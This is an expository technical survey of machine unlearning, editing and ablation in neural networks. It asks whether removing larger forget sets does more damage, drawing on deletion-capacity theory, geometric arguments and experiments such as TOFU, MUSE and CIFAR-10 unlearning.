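# Does Removing More From a Neural Network Do More Damage? Evidence From Unlearning, Editing and Ablation

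## What is removed, and how the loss is measured

Machine unlearning means changing a trained neural network so that it loses part of what it learned and keeps the rest. People want this for different reasons. Article 17 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, lets people demand the erasure of their personal data, which may have been used to train a model. Newspapers have sued AI companies over articles in training sets. A developer may want to remove knowledge that would help someone make a dangerous virus before publishing a model's weights. Training a new network without the unwanted material would meet all of these needs, but doing so each time costs too much with large models, so researchers look for cheaper ways to get nearly the same result.

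Removal requests differ in size by orders of magnitude, from one author's biography to a whole subject such as virology. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark of 200 invented authors with 20 question-answer pairs each, so one author makes up 0.5% of it and a tenth of the biographies comes to 400 pairs. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) removed every viral protein, some 435,000 sequences, from the training data of models that learn from amino-acid sequences much as a chatbot's model learns from text. We can test whether removing more does worse damage only after defining what counts as "more" and what counts as "worse".

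In this literature, the forget set is the examples, facts or domain that the model should lose, and the retain set is the examples or knowledge that it should keep. The retrained model is trained from scratch without the forget set, and researchers use it as the reference for perfect removal.

### Four ways to take something out

Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights in small steps to make the training text more probable. Gradient ascent, the simplest unlearning method, adjusts them to make the forget set less probable. In *SoK*, a survey of the field, Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025) note that gradient ascent is highly sensitive to its settings and can badly degrade the whole model. Many later methods therefore add a second term to keep performance on the retain set steady. Ren and colleagues also doubt that gradient-based methods always remove knowledge. Some may only suppress it,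 so that the network still encodes a fact but no longer outputs it.

Knowledge editing changes the weights so that the model outputs a new answer in place of a stored one, such as a different birthplace for an author. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, count an edit as removal only to the extent that someone has tested for remains of the old association. *LLM unbranding* (2026) warns that editing, which overwrites specific associations, often works poorly when the forget set is complex and spread out.

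Ablation switches off parts of a network, such as neurons or attention heads, usually by setting them to zero. It can remove knowledge selectively only if that knowledge sits in an identifiable part of the network, a property called localization. In *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), Shilov, Cloud and colleagues forced localization during training. They reserved a few neurons and heads for biology, let articles labelled as biology update only those, and set them to zero at the end. *Memorization Sinks* (2025) used a similar scheme for memorized passages. The resulting model was weaker even before the reserved neurons were switched off, and localization alone did not prevent the removal from doing damage.

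Developers can avoid having to remove knowledge from a model by filtering it out of the training data. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) filtered out text related to biological threats and reported only minor effects on general capabilities. Developers still have to decide how broad the filter should be. Shilov and colleagues compared a weak filter, which dropped only Wikipedia articles classed as biology, with a strict one that also dropped articles classed as medicine, chemistry and earth science.

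### Units that do not convert

The removed fraction is the amount removed relative to the whole, and its unit depends on the method. Work on gradient-based unlearning mostly counts training examples. Filtering studies count tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads) or sequences, editing studies count edits, and ablation studies count neurons or heads. Policy discussions tend to describe breadth, as in "all of virology", and there is no fixed way to convert between any of these measures.

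The experiments by Shilov and colleagues show that the share of a network assigned to a topic or language can differ greatly from its share of the training data. Biology made up 3.7% of the tokens in their Wikipedia corpus, and they gave it one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 hidden units in each layer, or about 1.6% of the hidden units. In another experiment, they removed Spanish from a model trained on every story in both English and Spanish. Spanish accounted for half of the stories but also got one head and 64 hidden units per layer, this time out of 2,048. Because the researchers chose these numbers, they don't measure how much of a network a subject needs, but they do show that a share of neurons can't be read as a share of knowledge.

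Breadth and data volume come apart too. Maiwald and colleagues used four nested filters:

| What the filter removes | Share of protein sequences |
|---|---|
| Families of human-infecting viruses | 0.113% |
| Families of viruses that infect any eukaryote (animals, plants, fungi) | 0.264% |
| All viruses | 0.878% |
| All viruses and closely similar non-viral proteins | 4.77% |

The last step increases the number of removed sequences more than fivefold but adds no viruses, so the fraction removed hardly changes when measured by subject.

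Even the number of examples in a forget set can differ from the number of facts it covers. *Confess What You Know* (2026) tried to reconstruct the forget set for 20 TOFU authors without access to the 400 original question-answer pairs. One reconstruction produced 757 pairs. Removing the hallucinated ones left 300, and this smaller set agreed better with the original facts. Similarly, *From Domains to Instances* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) built a forget set for the Harry Potter books that was half the size of earlier ones and closer to the subject. A study that reports only the number of examples may therefore be comparing amounts of repetition or noise.

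### Size and shape

Even when removals are counted in the same unit, removing 400 scattered facts is a different task from removing 400 facts about one subject. The clearest demonstration comes from image classifiers. CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes, with 5,000 training images per class, so one class is a tenth of the training data. In *Sample-Grained Approximate Unlearning with Provable Per-Sample Bounds*, Xiao, Jin and colleagues (2026) achieved perfect removal by retraining a network without a random tenth of the data and, separately, without one whole class. The network retrained without a random tenth still classified 94.02% of the missing images correctly, since it had seen plenty of similar ones. It had lost only the traces of individual pictures. The network retrained without a class got 0% of that class right, so in that case removal eliminated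 the skill itself.

It is less clear which of these is harder. *CoUn* (2025) found class removal relatively easy, since further training on the retain set alone brought the model close to the retrained one. It attributes this to low entanglement, meaning that forget and retain knowledge overlap little in their representations or parameters. In *Stake the Points* (2026), however, two of the older techniques became unstable when deleting a tenth of the classes and damaged what should have stayed. *Forgetting Has Neighbors* (2026) deleted 90% of one class and kept the rest, and the competing methods lost accuracy sharply on images close to the forget set. Plausibly, a whole class is easy to delete because no near neighbours remain to protect, though that does not explain the unstable methods.

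Choosing a harder forget set of the same size does not worsen the results of every unlearning method. *Challenging Forgets* (2024) compared a random 1% of CIFAR-10 with a worst-case 1%. With the worst-case set, the average gap to the retrained model grew from 3.67 to 4.36 points for simple fine-tuning but shrank from 4.07 to 1.73 for EU-k.

In language models, too, the damage depends on which facts are in the forget set, even when the number of examples stays the same. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) compared two forget sets of 236 examples each. One contained only target facts, and the other included supporting facts from which a model could infer the targets. Under all five unlearning methods, the second set produced higher forgetting scores, by 0.033 to 0.167 on a scale from 0 to 1, and lower scores on nearby knowledge. With gradient ascent, the score for nearby knowledge was 0.857 with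 the first set and 0.745 with the second.

### Why the retrained model is the right reference

A network trained on less data will usually be somewhat worse, so comparing an unlearned model with the original counts unavoidable losses against the unlearning method. Comparing it instead with a model retrained without the forget set separates those losses from the damage the method causes. Xiao and colleagues measured retrained models at several removed fractions of CIFAR-10. Their network reached 94.68% test accuracy on the full data. The table compares the retrained models with SalUn, a gradient-based method that mainly alters the weights most relevant to the forget set.

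| Training images removed at random | Test accuracy, retrained model | Test accuracy, SalUn | SalUn minus retrained (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 94.65% | 94.45% | −0.20 |
| 10% | 94.12% | 94.41% | +0.29 |
| 20% | 93.84% | 92.36% | −1.48 |
| 50% | 92.68% | 89.88% | −2.80 |

Removing 5% of the training data has no measurable effect on accuracy, because the difference of 0.03 points from the full-data model is far smaller than the variation between training runs. Removing half lowers accuracy by 2 points even when the removal is perfect. With SalUn at 50%, accuracy is 4.8 points below the original network's. Two of those points come from having less data. The other 2.8 are collateral damage, meaning loss on retained knowledge beyond what the retrained model would show. Treating the whole drop from the original network as collateral damage would overstate it by 70%, though collateral damage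 does grow with the removed fraction here. The retrained models also classified practically all of the retained training images correctly at every fraction, so the unavoidable loss appears only on new images, and a study that tests only on the retained training data will miss it.

When data is deleted at random, what remains resembles what was removed. Removing a separate domain can have a quite different effect. The widest filter that Maiwald and colleagues applied completely removed 4.77% of the data. At 650 million parameters, this raised prediction error on viral proteins by 0.161 nats (the unit of the loss). Error on non-viral proteins barely changed, staying within 0.008 nats of the unfiltered model's at every model size.

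For large language models, it is harder to obtain a reference model retrained without the removed data. Outsiders rarely have the full training corpus, as Xu and colleagues note, so benchmarks use a substitute. TOFU fine-tunes a model on information about invented authors and builds the reference by fine-tuning on the retained authors alone. The problem is harder for a dangerous capability, which may derive from records that nobody can list. Filtering experiments produce their own reference, because the filtered model is trained without whatever the filter caught, but researchers must still decide what to hold constant. Shilov and colleagues trained for the same number of steps with and without biology data. The filtered models did slightly better on general topics than the unfiltered one, because the steps no longer used for biology went to everything else.

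### Three outcomes and a curve

Besides causing collateral damage, removing more can weaken the forgetting itself, which is measured by how closely the model's behaviour on the forget set matches that of a model that never saw it. Low accuracy on the forget set is a poor test of this, because a model retrained without a random tenth of the images still classified 94% of them correctly. Xiao and colleagues instead use an attack that guesses whether an image was unlearned or was never in the training data, so 50% is chance. Against SalUn, the attack succeeded 74% of the time when 5% of the images were removed and 94% of the time when half were. Against their own method, SALA, it stayed near 52% at both sizes. Removing a larger set therefore doesn't always weaken forgetting, at least for random deletions from a small image classifier.

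The other outcome is recoverability, or how little further training or prompting brings the removed knowledge back. Shilov and colleagues measured it by fine-tuning their Wikipedia models on biology until they matched the biology performance of a model that had never lost the knowledge. This took 13 million tokens of biology text after RMU, an unlearning method that scrambles the model's internal representations of the forget set. It took 85 million after the weak filter and 92 million after the strict filter. For image classifiers, *Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026) adds a useful condition by measuring how much of a deleted class an attacker can recover for a given loss of accuracy on the retained classes.

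Almost any method can produce more forgetting if it is allowed to do more collateral damage, so a single pair of scores is not very informative. A trade-off curve shows how much retained performance a method loses at each level of forgetting. *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs* (2025) plots this curve by varying the one parameter that balances the two aims and scoring the resulting model at each value. *Neuralyzing the Trace* (2026) varies the strength of its intervention in much the same way and averages the results over five independent runs.

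If a method forgets more and does more damage with a 10% forget set than with a 1% one, it may simply have moved along the same curve of damage against forgetting. Removal has become harder only if the curve itself has shifted, so that the same degree of forgetting does more damage. The two are easy to confuse because larger forget sets often get more training steps. Maini and colleagues, for example, increase computation in proportion to the forget set, so forgetting 20 authors can involve ten times as many updates as forgetting two.

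### All at once or in instalments

A developer may also remove the same fraction in one go, by applying the method to the whole forget set, or successively, by handling requests as they arrive. In successive removal, each request starts from a model that earlier requests have already altered, so errors can accumulate. The reference model also changes, because each request requires a new retrained model.

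Xiao and colleagues tested eight successive requests to remove 1,000 CIFAR-10 images each, 16% of the training data in total. The retrained model's test accuracy fell from 94.57% after the first request to 93.70% after the eighth. SALA was 0.13 points below the retrained model after the first request and 1.13 points below after the eighth. In a separate experiment that removed 20% of the data at once, SALA finished 0.60 points above the retrained model. The widening gap across the eight requests may not reflect accumulating damage, because SALA's accuracy after the eighth request varied by about 1.5 points between runs, and a variant of the method that needs less computation showed no decline.

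## What theory predicts as more is removed

SalUn fell further behind the retrained model as the forget set grew, but an experiment on one method can't show whether every method would do the same. For simple models, mathematicians can prove what the best possible method would achieve. Sekhari, Acharya and colleagues (2021), in *Remember What You Want to Forget*, framed the problem in terms of deletion capacity, the largest number of training examples a method can delete while the model still performs well on new data.

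### Deletion capacity

To make this exact, we need a standard for deletion and a standard for performance. Sekhari and colleagues compare the unlearned model with the retrained one. Training and unlearning may both involve chance, so they compare probabilities. For any set of possible models, the probability that the unlearned model is in the set must be at most e^ε times the probability that the retrained model is, plus a small δ. The same must hold with the two models swapped. If ε and δ are both zero, the two models are indistinguishable. If ε is 1 and δ is zero, the probabilities may differ by a factor of up to about 2.7.

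Performance means excess risk, which is the model's expected loss on new examples from the same source as the training data, minus the lowest expected loss that any setting of its parameters could reach. The deletion capacity is the largest number m of examples that can be deleted while the average excess risk stays at or below 0.01, even if an adversary chooses the examples. The value 0.01 is a convention, and any other small constant would do.

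Deletions chosen by an adversary can do much more damage than random ones. Sekhari and colleagues give the example of a model with a single parameter, which estimates the average of n fair coin flips recorded as 0 or 1. Exact unlearning only requires subtracting the deleted flips from the total and dividing by the number left. But if half of the flips were ones, an adversary who deletes m flips, all of them ones, lowers the estimate below the true value of 0.5 by m/(2(n − m)). Under squared loss, the excess risk is the square of that shift. It is 0.00003 when the adversary deletes 1% of the flips and 0.003 at 10%, and it reaches the limit of 0.01 at a sixth. Deleting a random sixth of a large sample would hardly move the estimate.

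All of this comes from having less data, and less representative data. It is not collateral damage, since retraining on the remaining data gives exactly the same answer. Sekhari and colleagues prove that for some loss functions this effect alone caps the deletion capacity at a fixed fraction of the training set, even for a method that has access to every remaining example.

### A million examples and ten thousand parameters

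One way to prepare for deletion is differential privacy, which adds enough noise during training that no single example noticeably affects the result. If the noise is strong enough to hide any m examples at once, the developer can meet a request to delete m examples without changing the model. But the noise needed grows with the number of parameters, d. Sekhari and colleagues show that for convex losses, which are bowl-shaped and so have no false minima where training could get stuck, this approach can delete on the order of n/√d of the n training examples.

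Their own method does better because it takes into account which examples are deleted. After training, the developer stores the Hessian, a d-by-d matrix of second derivatives that describes how the loss curves around the trained parameters. When a deletion request arrives, the method subtracts the deleted examples' contribution from this matrix, uses the result to estimate where the minimum has moved, moves the parameters there in one step (a Newton step) and adds a little noise to mask the remaining error. For strongly convex losses, which curve upward by at least some minimum amount everywhere, the distance between the original and the retrained model is at most proportional to m/n. After the Newton step, the remaining distance is at most proportional to (m/n)², so the method needs much less noise. This raises the capacity to the order of n/d^(1/4). The result extends to convex losses in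 general, provided that neither the loss nor its curvature changes too abruptly.

With n = 1,000,000 examples and d = 10,000 parameters, √d is 100 and d^(1/4) is 10. The method based on differential privacy can then delete about 10,000 examples, or 1% of the data, and the Newton method about 100,000, or 10%.

These figures set ε and every constant and logarithm to 1, which makes both methods look better than they are. Setting δ to one in a million lowers the figures to roughly 2,700 and 52,000. *Tight Bounds for Machine Unlearning via Differential Privacy* (Huang and Canonne, 2023) shows how the first figure depends on the tolerated excess risk α. The capacity is of order nεα/√(d log(1/δ)), and for the hardest convex losses no method that keeps only the trained model can exceed it. Setting α to 0.01 instead of absorbing it into a constant, with the logarithm again set to 1, lowers the first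 figure from 10,000 examples to 100. For strongly convex losses √α replaces α, which gives 1,000. The tenfold ratio between the two original figures is more informative than either figure alone.

Regehr, Kamath and Lowy (2026), in *Near-Optimal Machine Unlearning Utility for Smooth Strongly Convex Losses*, come closest to answering the question of size directly. They prove that the lowest excess risk any method can guarantee is of the order

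1/n + (m/n)² · e^(−2ε/(d+2)),

up to a factor that depends on the shape of the loss. The first term is ordinary sampling error, which is there even if nobody asks for a deletion. The second is the penalty for unlearning. Plain retraining has a penalty of (m/n)², so the exponential factor is all that a cleverer method could gain, and it only helps when ε is much larger than d. With 10,000 parameters, that would let the two models' probabilities differ by a factor of more than e^10,000, which is no protection worth having. For practical purposes, then, retraining is as accurate as unlearning gets in this setting.

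Regehr and colleagues also tightened the analysis of the Newton method, showing that the method's excess risk is that of retraining plus a noise term of order d(m/n)⁴. The table uses the same million examples and 10,000 parameters, again with ε, constants and logarithms set to 1.

| Examples deleted | Sampling error | Penalty of retraining | Extra risk from the Newton method's noise |
|---|---|---|---|
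| 1,000 (0.1%) | 0.000001 | 0.000001 | 0.00000001 |
| 10,000 (1%) | 0.000001 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 100,000 (10%) | 0.000001 | 0.01 | 1 |

Only the last column shows collateral damage. Doubling the removed fraction multiplies the penalty of retraining by 4 and the Newton method's extra risk by 16, so the Newton method adds little risk for small requests but a lot for large ones. To keep the extra risk below 0.01, the developer could remove only about 32,000 examples, compared with the 100,000 that the simpler formula gave.

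Capacity also depends on the kind of model. Wei, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Provable unlearning in topic modeling and downstream tasks*, studied topic models, which treat a document as a bag of words drawn from a few subjects. They describe these as perhaps the simplest language models. Their method can delete a number of documents on the order of the corpus size divided by r²√(vr), where r is the number of topics and v is the vocabulary size. For a million documents and a vocabulary of 10,000 words, that is about 32 documents with 10 topics and about 6 with 20. Fine-tuning the model for a simple classification task can raise the capacity by up to a factor of r, as long as nobody can use the underlying model separately.

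The standard for deletion can also be relaxed. *System-Aware Unlearning Algorithms* (Lu, Sekhari and Sridharan, 2025) assumes that an attacker can obtain at most what the system has stored, rather than all of the remaining data. Deletion is then easier in a system that stores less, because the attacker can obtain less.

### Why the bounds stop short of large networks

A large network violates nearly every assumption behind these results. Its loss isn't convex, which Ren and colleagues call a key barrier to certified unlearning, meaning unlearning with a proof of closeness to the retrained model. The Newton method needs an invertible Hessian and a starting point at an exact or nearly exact minimum of the training loss. Qiao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Hessian-Free Online Certified Unlearning* that neither is guaranteed for a deep network. The Hessian would also be too large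 to store, with about 5 × 10^19 entries for a model with 7 billion parameters.

Qiao and colleagues avoid the Hessian by tracking, for each training example, a vector that approximates how the final weights would have differed without it. They delete an example by adding its vector to the weights, and delete several by adding the sum of their vectors. The method doesn't require convexity, but it needs a separate vector for every training example, each with as many entries as the model has weights.

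In other proofs for non-convex losses, the amount of noise to add depends on how sharply the loss can bend, so this limit must be known. According to *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (2025), this requirement in effect excludes modern networks, because the limit is hard to compute for them.

Ordinary development practices can also make unlearning harder. Suriyakumar and Wilson (2022), in *Algorithms that Approximate Data Removal*, matched the n/d^(1/4) bound for requests that arrive in a stream, but they also proved that the approximate methods of the time fail if the developer used the deleted examples to choose training settings. Language models also learn in stages, from general text to instructions to particular tasks. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) gives theory and experiments in which the result of unlearning with the forget set alone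 depends on the order of those stages, so no single procedure of this kind can match retraining for every order. The argument doesn't cover methods that can also use the retain set.

Even without stages, the forget set and the trained model may not contain enough information to determine what the model should be after deletion. Imagine a model that records only the largest number in its training data. The sets {3, 9} and {5, 9} both produce 9, but after deleting the 9, the right answer is 3 for the first set and 5 for the second. *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (Radić, Singhal and Sanyal, 2026) uses this kind of ambiguity to derive lower bounds on the error for several standard learning algorithms. It concludes that a model designed for such deletion may have to retain more about its training data than an ordinarily trained model does.

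Deletion capacity is also poorly suited to removing a hazardous domain. Excess risk is averaged over the distribution the original data came from, including whatever the developer wants to remove. If a model loses virology, its errors on virology questions raise the excess risk, even though the developer wanted those errors. Deletion capacity does suit privacy requests, where the model should keep its skills and lose only individual records.

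### Erasing directions from a layer

Simple geometry gives a rough baseline for networks, though it leaves out most of what a real network does. In this illustration, a layer represents each piece of knowledge as a direction in a space of d dimensions, and removing the knowledge means setting everything along that direction to zero. The baseline is the effect that erasing m random directions has on a retained vector of length 1.

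We can choose axes so that the erased directions fill exactly m of them. The squares of the vector's d components add up to 1. Because the erased directions are random, each axis holds an average of 1/d of the squared length, so erasing m of them removes an average of m/d. In a layer with 4,096 dimensions, that is 1% for m = 40, 24% for m = 1,000 and 50% for m = 2,048. Individual vectors stay close to the average, with a standard deviation of about one percentage point at m = 1,000. Damage in this baseline therefore grows in proportion to the number of directions removed.

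Erasure does more damage to related knowledge. Suppose the retained vector has a correlation (cosine) of c with one of the erased directions, as a fact about vaccines might have with a direction for viruses. Erasing that direction removes a fraction c² of the vector's squared length, and erasing the other m − 1 directions removes, on average, (m − 1)/(d − 1) of what is left. The total expected loss is c² + (1 − c²)(m − 1)/(d − 1).

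| Directions erased, of 4,096 | Loss, unrelated vector | Loss, vector with a correlation of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1.0% | 9.9% |
| 1,000 | 24.4% | 31.2% |
| 2,048 | 50.0% | 54.5% |

A modest correlation between retained and erased directions makes a small removal ten times as damaging but adds little to the damage from a large one. Correlation among the erased directions reduces the damage. If 1,000 facts about one subject all lie within 100 dimensions, erasing them removes only 2.4% of an unrelated vector. Removing a narrow domain should therefore do little damage except to closely related knowledge.

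Most serious methods try to protect what should be retained. A layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, and a developer can look for a change to that matrix that alters the output for m unwanted inputs and leaves it unchanged for k retained ones. Such a change always exists if all k + m inputs are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. They can be independent only while k + m is at most d, the number of dimensions in the input. If the retained inputs take up 3,000 of 4,096 dimensions, up to 1,096 removals are possible without damaging them. After that, each new removal must disturb something retained or remain incomplete. Some knowledge-editing methods protect retained inputs in this way, but the protection can fail as edits accumulate.

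Damage should start before the unprotected dimensions run out, because the change can act only on the part of an unwanted input that lies outside the protected dimensions. For the first removal, that part holds about 27% of the input's squared length, so the weights must change about 1.9 times as much as they would without protection. If each removal must also leave the earlier ones intact, the share falls to about 2.4% by the thousandth removal, and the factor rises to 6.5. For the last removal, the factor is around 64. Large changes also affect every input the developer did not protect, which in a language model is most inputs.

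### When no small step can satisfy both aims

Chen, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Can It Be?*, derived an exact condition that also applies to non-convex networks, at the price of looking at only one small step at a time. The gradient of a loss is the direction in weight space in which that loss rises fastest. Call the gradient for the forget set g_f and the one for the retain set g_r. An unlearning step of length at most R should raise the forget loss by at least Q and should not raise the retain loss. Chen and colleagues treat both losses as straight lines over so short a distance and prove that no such step exists if and only if

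g_r · g_f > √(‖g_r‖²‖g_f‖² − Q²‖g_r‖²/R²).

They call the resulting loss of retained performance collateral forgetting. Geometrically, the formula means that if the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, a step at the limit can use only the part of g_f at right angles to g_r, because anything more would raise the retain loss. That part has length ‖g_f‖ sin θ, where θ is the angle between the gradients, so the forget loss can rise by at most R‖g_f‖ sin θ. Collateral forgetting is unavoidable when Q is larger than this. A developer who demands half of the greatest possible increase in forget loss per step cannot avoid it when the angle is below 30 degrees. For one who demands a tenth, the threshold is about 6 degrees, so demanding less per step helps unless the gradients are almost parallel.

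The size of the forget set doesn't appear in the condition. Chen and colleagues tested the condition on CIFAR-10 with forget sets of constant size, ranging from a single class to a random mixture of all classes. Their measure of hardness, the product g_r · g_f, rose with the share of mixed-in images, with a correlation of at least 0.986. It was also higher for a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model when the retain set contained paraphrases of the forget set. On this account, a larger forget set is harder to unlearn only if it brings the two gradients closer together.

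In one result that does bear on quantity, hardness increased as unlearning continued in a longer run on CIFAR-10. Chen and colleagues attribute the increase to "less room for maneuvering". This resembles the layer that is running out of free dimensions, although the network forgot the same set more thoroughly rather than forgetting a larger one.

Retrained networks still classify most randomly deleted images correctly, so perfect removal would barely raise the loss on them. Part of the hardness measured for the random mixture therefore comes from requiring that loss to rise at every step, which goes beyond what retraining would do. Collateral forgetting here also means a drop from the model's own previous performance, rather than from the retrained model's.

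### What experiments should find

For scattered examples, the theory predicts that damage grows gradually, with no size at which removal suddenly becomes impossible. Damage may grow faster than proportionally. In the convex setting, a good shortcut stays close to retraining for small requests but quickly gets worse as requests grow. Adjacent knowledge should suffer early, even when the removal is small. A threshold should appear mainly with methods that shield retained knowledge, where damage stays low over a long range and then rises steeply when free dimensions run short. No theorem gives the location of that rise in a real network, because it depends on how many dimensions the retained knowledge already occupies, and if it occupies all of them, there is no low-damage range.

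## Unlearning larger and larger sets in one go

The most direct test of the theory is to apply one unlearning method to the same model with forget sets of several sizes, and measure what the model loses each time. In language models, researchers have mostly done this with gradient ascent and negative preference optimization. Gradient ascent breaks down so easily that early results made it look almost impossible to remove more than a few percent of a dataset. Later results are better, but several of the experiments changed more than the size of the forget set.

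### Why gradient ascent runs away

A language model assigns a probability p to each possible answer to a question. Gradient ascent makes the answers in the forget set less probable by minimizing this loss:

L_GA = average of log p over the forget set.

The natural logarithm of a probability falls without limit as the probability approaches zero. It is −2.3 at 10% and −6.9 at 0.1%. The loss can therefore always go lower, so training never converges.

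Gradient ascent also pushes hardest on the examples that the model has already forgotten. In a simple classifier, each step lowers the score of the correct answer by an amount proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that answer. This factor is 0.1 when p is 90% and 0.999 when p is 0.1%. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, call the result catastrophic collapse. When they used gradient ascent to remove 5% of TOFU, the benchmark of invented authors, the model's general performance quickly dropped to zero. The model briefly came to resemble the retrained one, then moved away from it and produced gibberish.

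### A loss that levels off

Zhang and colleagues proposed negative preference optimization (NPO) as a replacement. It derives from direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. NPO drops the preferred answers and treats the forget set as the rejected ones. If p₀ is the probability that the original model gave to an answer, the loss is

L_NPO = average of (2/β) · log(1 + (p/p₀)^β),

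where β is a positive number that the developer chooses. This loss can't go below zero. Its gradient is the same as that of gradient ascent, except that each example's contribution is multiplied by a weight:

w = 2p^β / (p^β + p₀^β).

At the start, p equals p₀, so w is 1 and the first step is the same as in gradient ascent. After that, w shrinks as unlearning lowers p. For a 20-token answer with β = 0.1, making each token about three times less probable makes the whole answer about 10 billion times less probable and reduces w to 0.18. Another threefold reduction per token brings w down to 0.02, after which the example has almost no influence on training. If β is very close to zero, w stays near 1 and NPO becomes gradient ascent again.

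Zhang and colleagues proved how much difference this makes for logistic regression, a simple classifier. They assumed that the forget examples are nearly unrelated to one another and that there are no more of them than the model has parameters. Under gradient ascent, the model's distance from its starting point then grows in proportion to the number of steps, but under NPO it grows only with the logarithm of that number. For example, if gradient ascent moves the score of each forgotten example by 0.1 per step, it moves the score by 10 after 100 steps and by 100 after 1,000. With the constants set to 1, NPO moves it by 2.4 after 100 steps and by 4.6 after 1,000.

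The theorem covers plain gradient descent. For language models, researchers generally use AdamW, an optimizer that rescales each update by the size of recent gradients and so may undo part of the shrinkage. The weights on examples still matter with AdamW, because they determine how much a forgotten example counts relative to the others and to any loss that protects retained knowledge.

### Four sizes of news archive

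Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024) soon tested NPO on real text in *MUSE*. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on BBC news articles that were newer than the model, then removed some of the articles with each of eight unlearning methods. To measure retained performance, they asked questions about other articles and scored how closely the answers matched the correct ones, from 0 to 100. A retrained model scored 55.0. The table shows the scores after they removed their smallest forget set, 0.8 million tokens.

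| Method | Alone | With ordinary training on retained articles | With a penalty for changed predictions on retained articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 27.3 | 44.8 |
| NPO | 0.0 | 40.5 | 45.4 |

Without protection, both methods ruined the model after a single pass through the forget set, which took about 12 updates. The penalty in the last column preserved more of the model but also made it forget less. Both models in that column scored about 50 on questions about the removed articles, compared with 33 for the retrained model.

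Lee and colleagues then increased the forget set in stages to 3.3 million tokens. Retained performance fell as the set grew. Retraining on the retained articles alone would produce the same model whatever the size of the forget set, so this decline is collateral damage. It came from the protected methods, because the unprotected ones had already lost all their retained performance.

In a companion test, the researchers split the same 3.3 million tokens into four parts and removed them one after another. Performance again tended to drop with each removal. Errors can accumulate over successive removals, but in these experiments even a single large removal did serious damage.

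The amount of protective text relative to the forget set also fell as the forget sets grew. The retained text used to protect the model came to 1.6 million tokens, twice the size of the smallest forget set but only half the size of the largest. Lee and colleagues concluded that the methods of 2024 were not ready for large-scale removal. Their results support this for the methods as tested, but don't show whether more protection would have prevented the decline.

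### From 1% to 90% of TOFU

Zhang and colleagues found that more protection can make a large difference. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model on all 200 TOFU authors and then unlearned larger and larger shares of them.

TOFU's test of forgetting compares the unlearned model with the retrained one. For each question in the forget set, it divides the average probability of five wrong answers by the probability of a correct one, after adjusting for length. This truth ratio is high when the model assigns more probability to wrong answers. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test then checks whether the two models' truth ratios could come from the same distribution. Zhang and colleagues counted a p-value above 0.05 as a pass, meaning the test had not detected a difference.

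TOFU measures retained performance with a single figure called model utility, the harmonic mean of nine scores. The scores come from applying three measures of answer quality to questions about each of three subjects: the invented authors not being unlearned, real authors, and general facts. Because the mean is harmonic, a single score near zero brings model utility close to zero.

| Share of authors removed | Question-answer pairs | Approximate updates in ten epochs | Methods that passed |
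|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 40 | 12 | NPO and some older methods |
| 5% | 200 | 62 | Only versions of NPO |
| 10% | 400 | 125 | Only versions of NPO; the one with a retain loss also kept utility high |
| 20% and 30% | 800 and 1,200 | 250 and 375 | Only NPO with a retain loss |
| 50% | 2,000 | 625 | NPO with a retain loss weighted 5 |
| 90% | 3,600 | 1,125 | NPO with a retain loss weighted 12 |

A retain loss adds ordinary training on retained examples to the unlearning. With the usual weight of 1 on that loss, NPO failed at 50%, with a p-value of about 0.001. It passed at 50% with a weight of 5 and at 90% with a weight of 12, and utility stayed above 0.55 in both cases.

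With a 10% forget set, increasing the weight on the retain loss from 0 to 2 improved both forgetting and utility. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the retain loss preserves the form of the answers while NPO removes the facts, so the model gives fluent wrong answers, as a retrained model would. Increasing the weight from 2 to 5 made forgetting worse at this size. The best weight therefore seems to increase with the size of the forget set, and a study that keeps it constant will make large removals look harder than they are. However, the researchers tuned the weight only for NPO, so we don't know how many of the older methods would also have passed with the same tuning.

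The result at 90% is less impressive than it sounds. Lee and colleagues count about 0.15 million tokens in TOFU, so removing nearly all of it removes less text than the smallest removal in their news test. The model had also learned these facts only recently, in a short round of fine-tuning. The target was a Llama 2 model that knew 20 invented authors instead of 200, so reaching it mostly means undoing the fine-tuning.

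The utility score at 90% is also a flawed test of retention. TOFU reserves 400 question-answer pairs for measuring what the model retains and never puts them in a forget set. When 90% of the authors are in the forget set, the reserved pairs are the only ones left to retain, so the retain loss trains the model on the same questions that supply three of the utility score's nine components.

### A pass mark that gets stricter

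Most methods passed at 1% and failed at 5% or 10%. The test also becomes stricter as the removal grows, so this is weaker evidence than it seems that larger removals are harder. The test uses 40 questions at 1%, 200 at 5% and at most 300 at 10%, and a statistical test with more data can detect smaller differences.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. If 50% of the retrained model's truth ratios lie below some value and 70% of the unlearned model's do, the gap at that value is 0.20. The standard formula for two samples of equal size gives the smallest gap at which a method fails.

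| Share removed | Questions tested | Distance at which a method fails | p-value for a distance of 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 40 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| 5% | 200 | 0.14 | 0.0007 |
| 10% | 300 | 0.11 | 0.00001 |

A method that left the model at a distance of 0.20 every time would pass comfortably at 1% and fail badly at 10%, without having become any worse. The number of methods that pass at each size is therefore a poor measure of how difficulty changes between 1% and 10%. Gradient ascent does still collapse, as the utility score and the gibberish also show.

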